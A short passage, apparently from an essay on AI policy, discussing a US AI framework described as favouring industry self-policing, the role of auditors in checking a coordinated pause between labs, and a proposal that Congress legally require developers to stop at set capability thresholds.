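None of this commits a company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors could still help with a later pause, since labs would need someone to check that their rivals had stopped. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Such a law would also mean that a careful lab didn't have to stop alone, at least among American companies.
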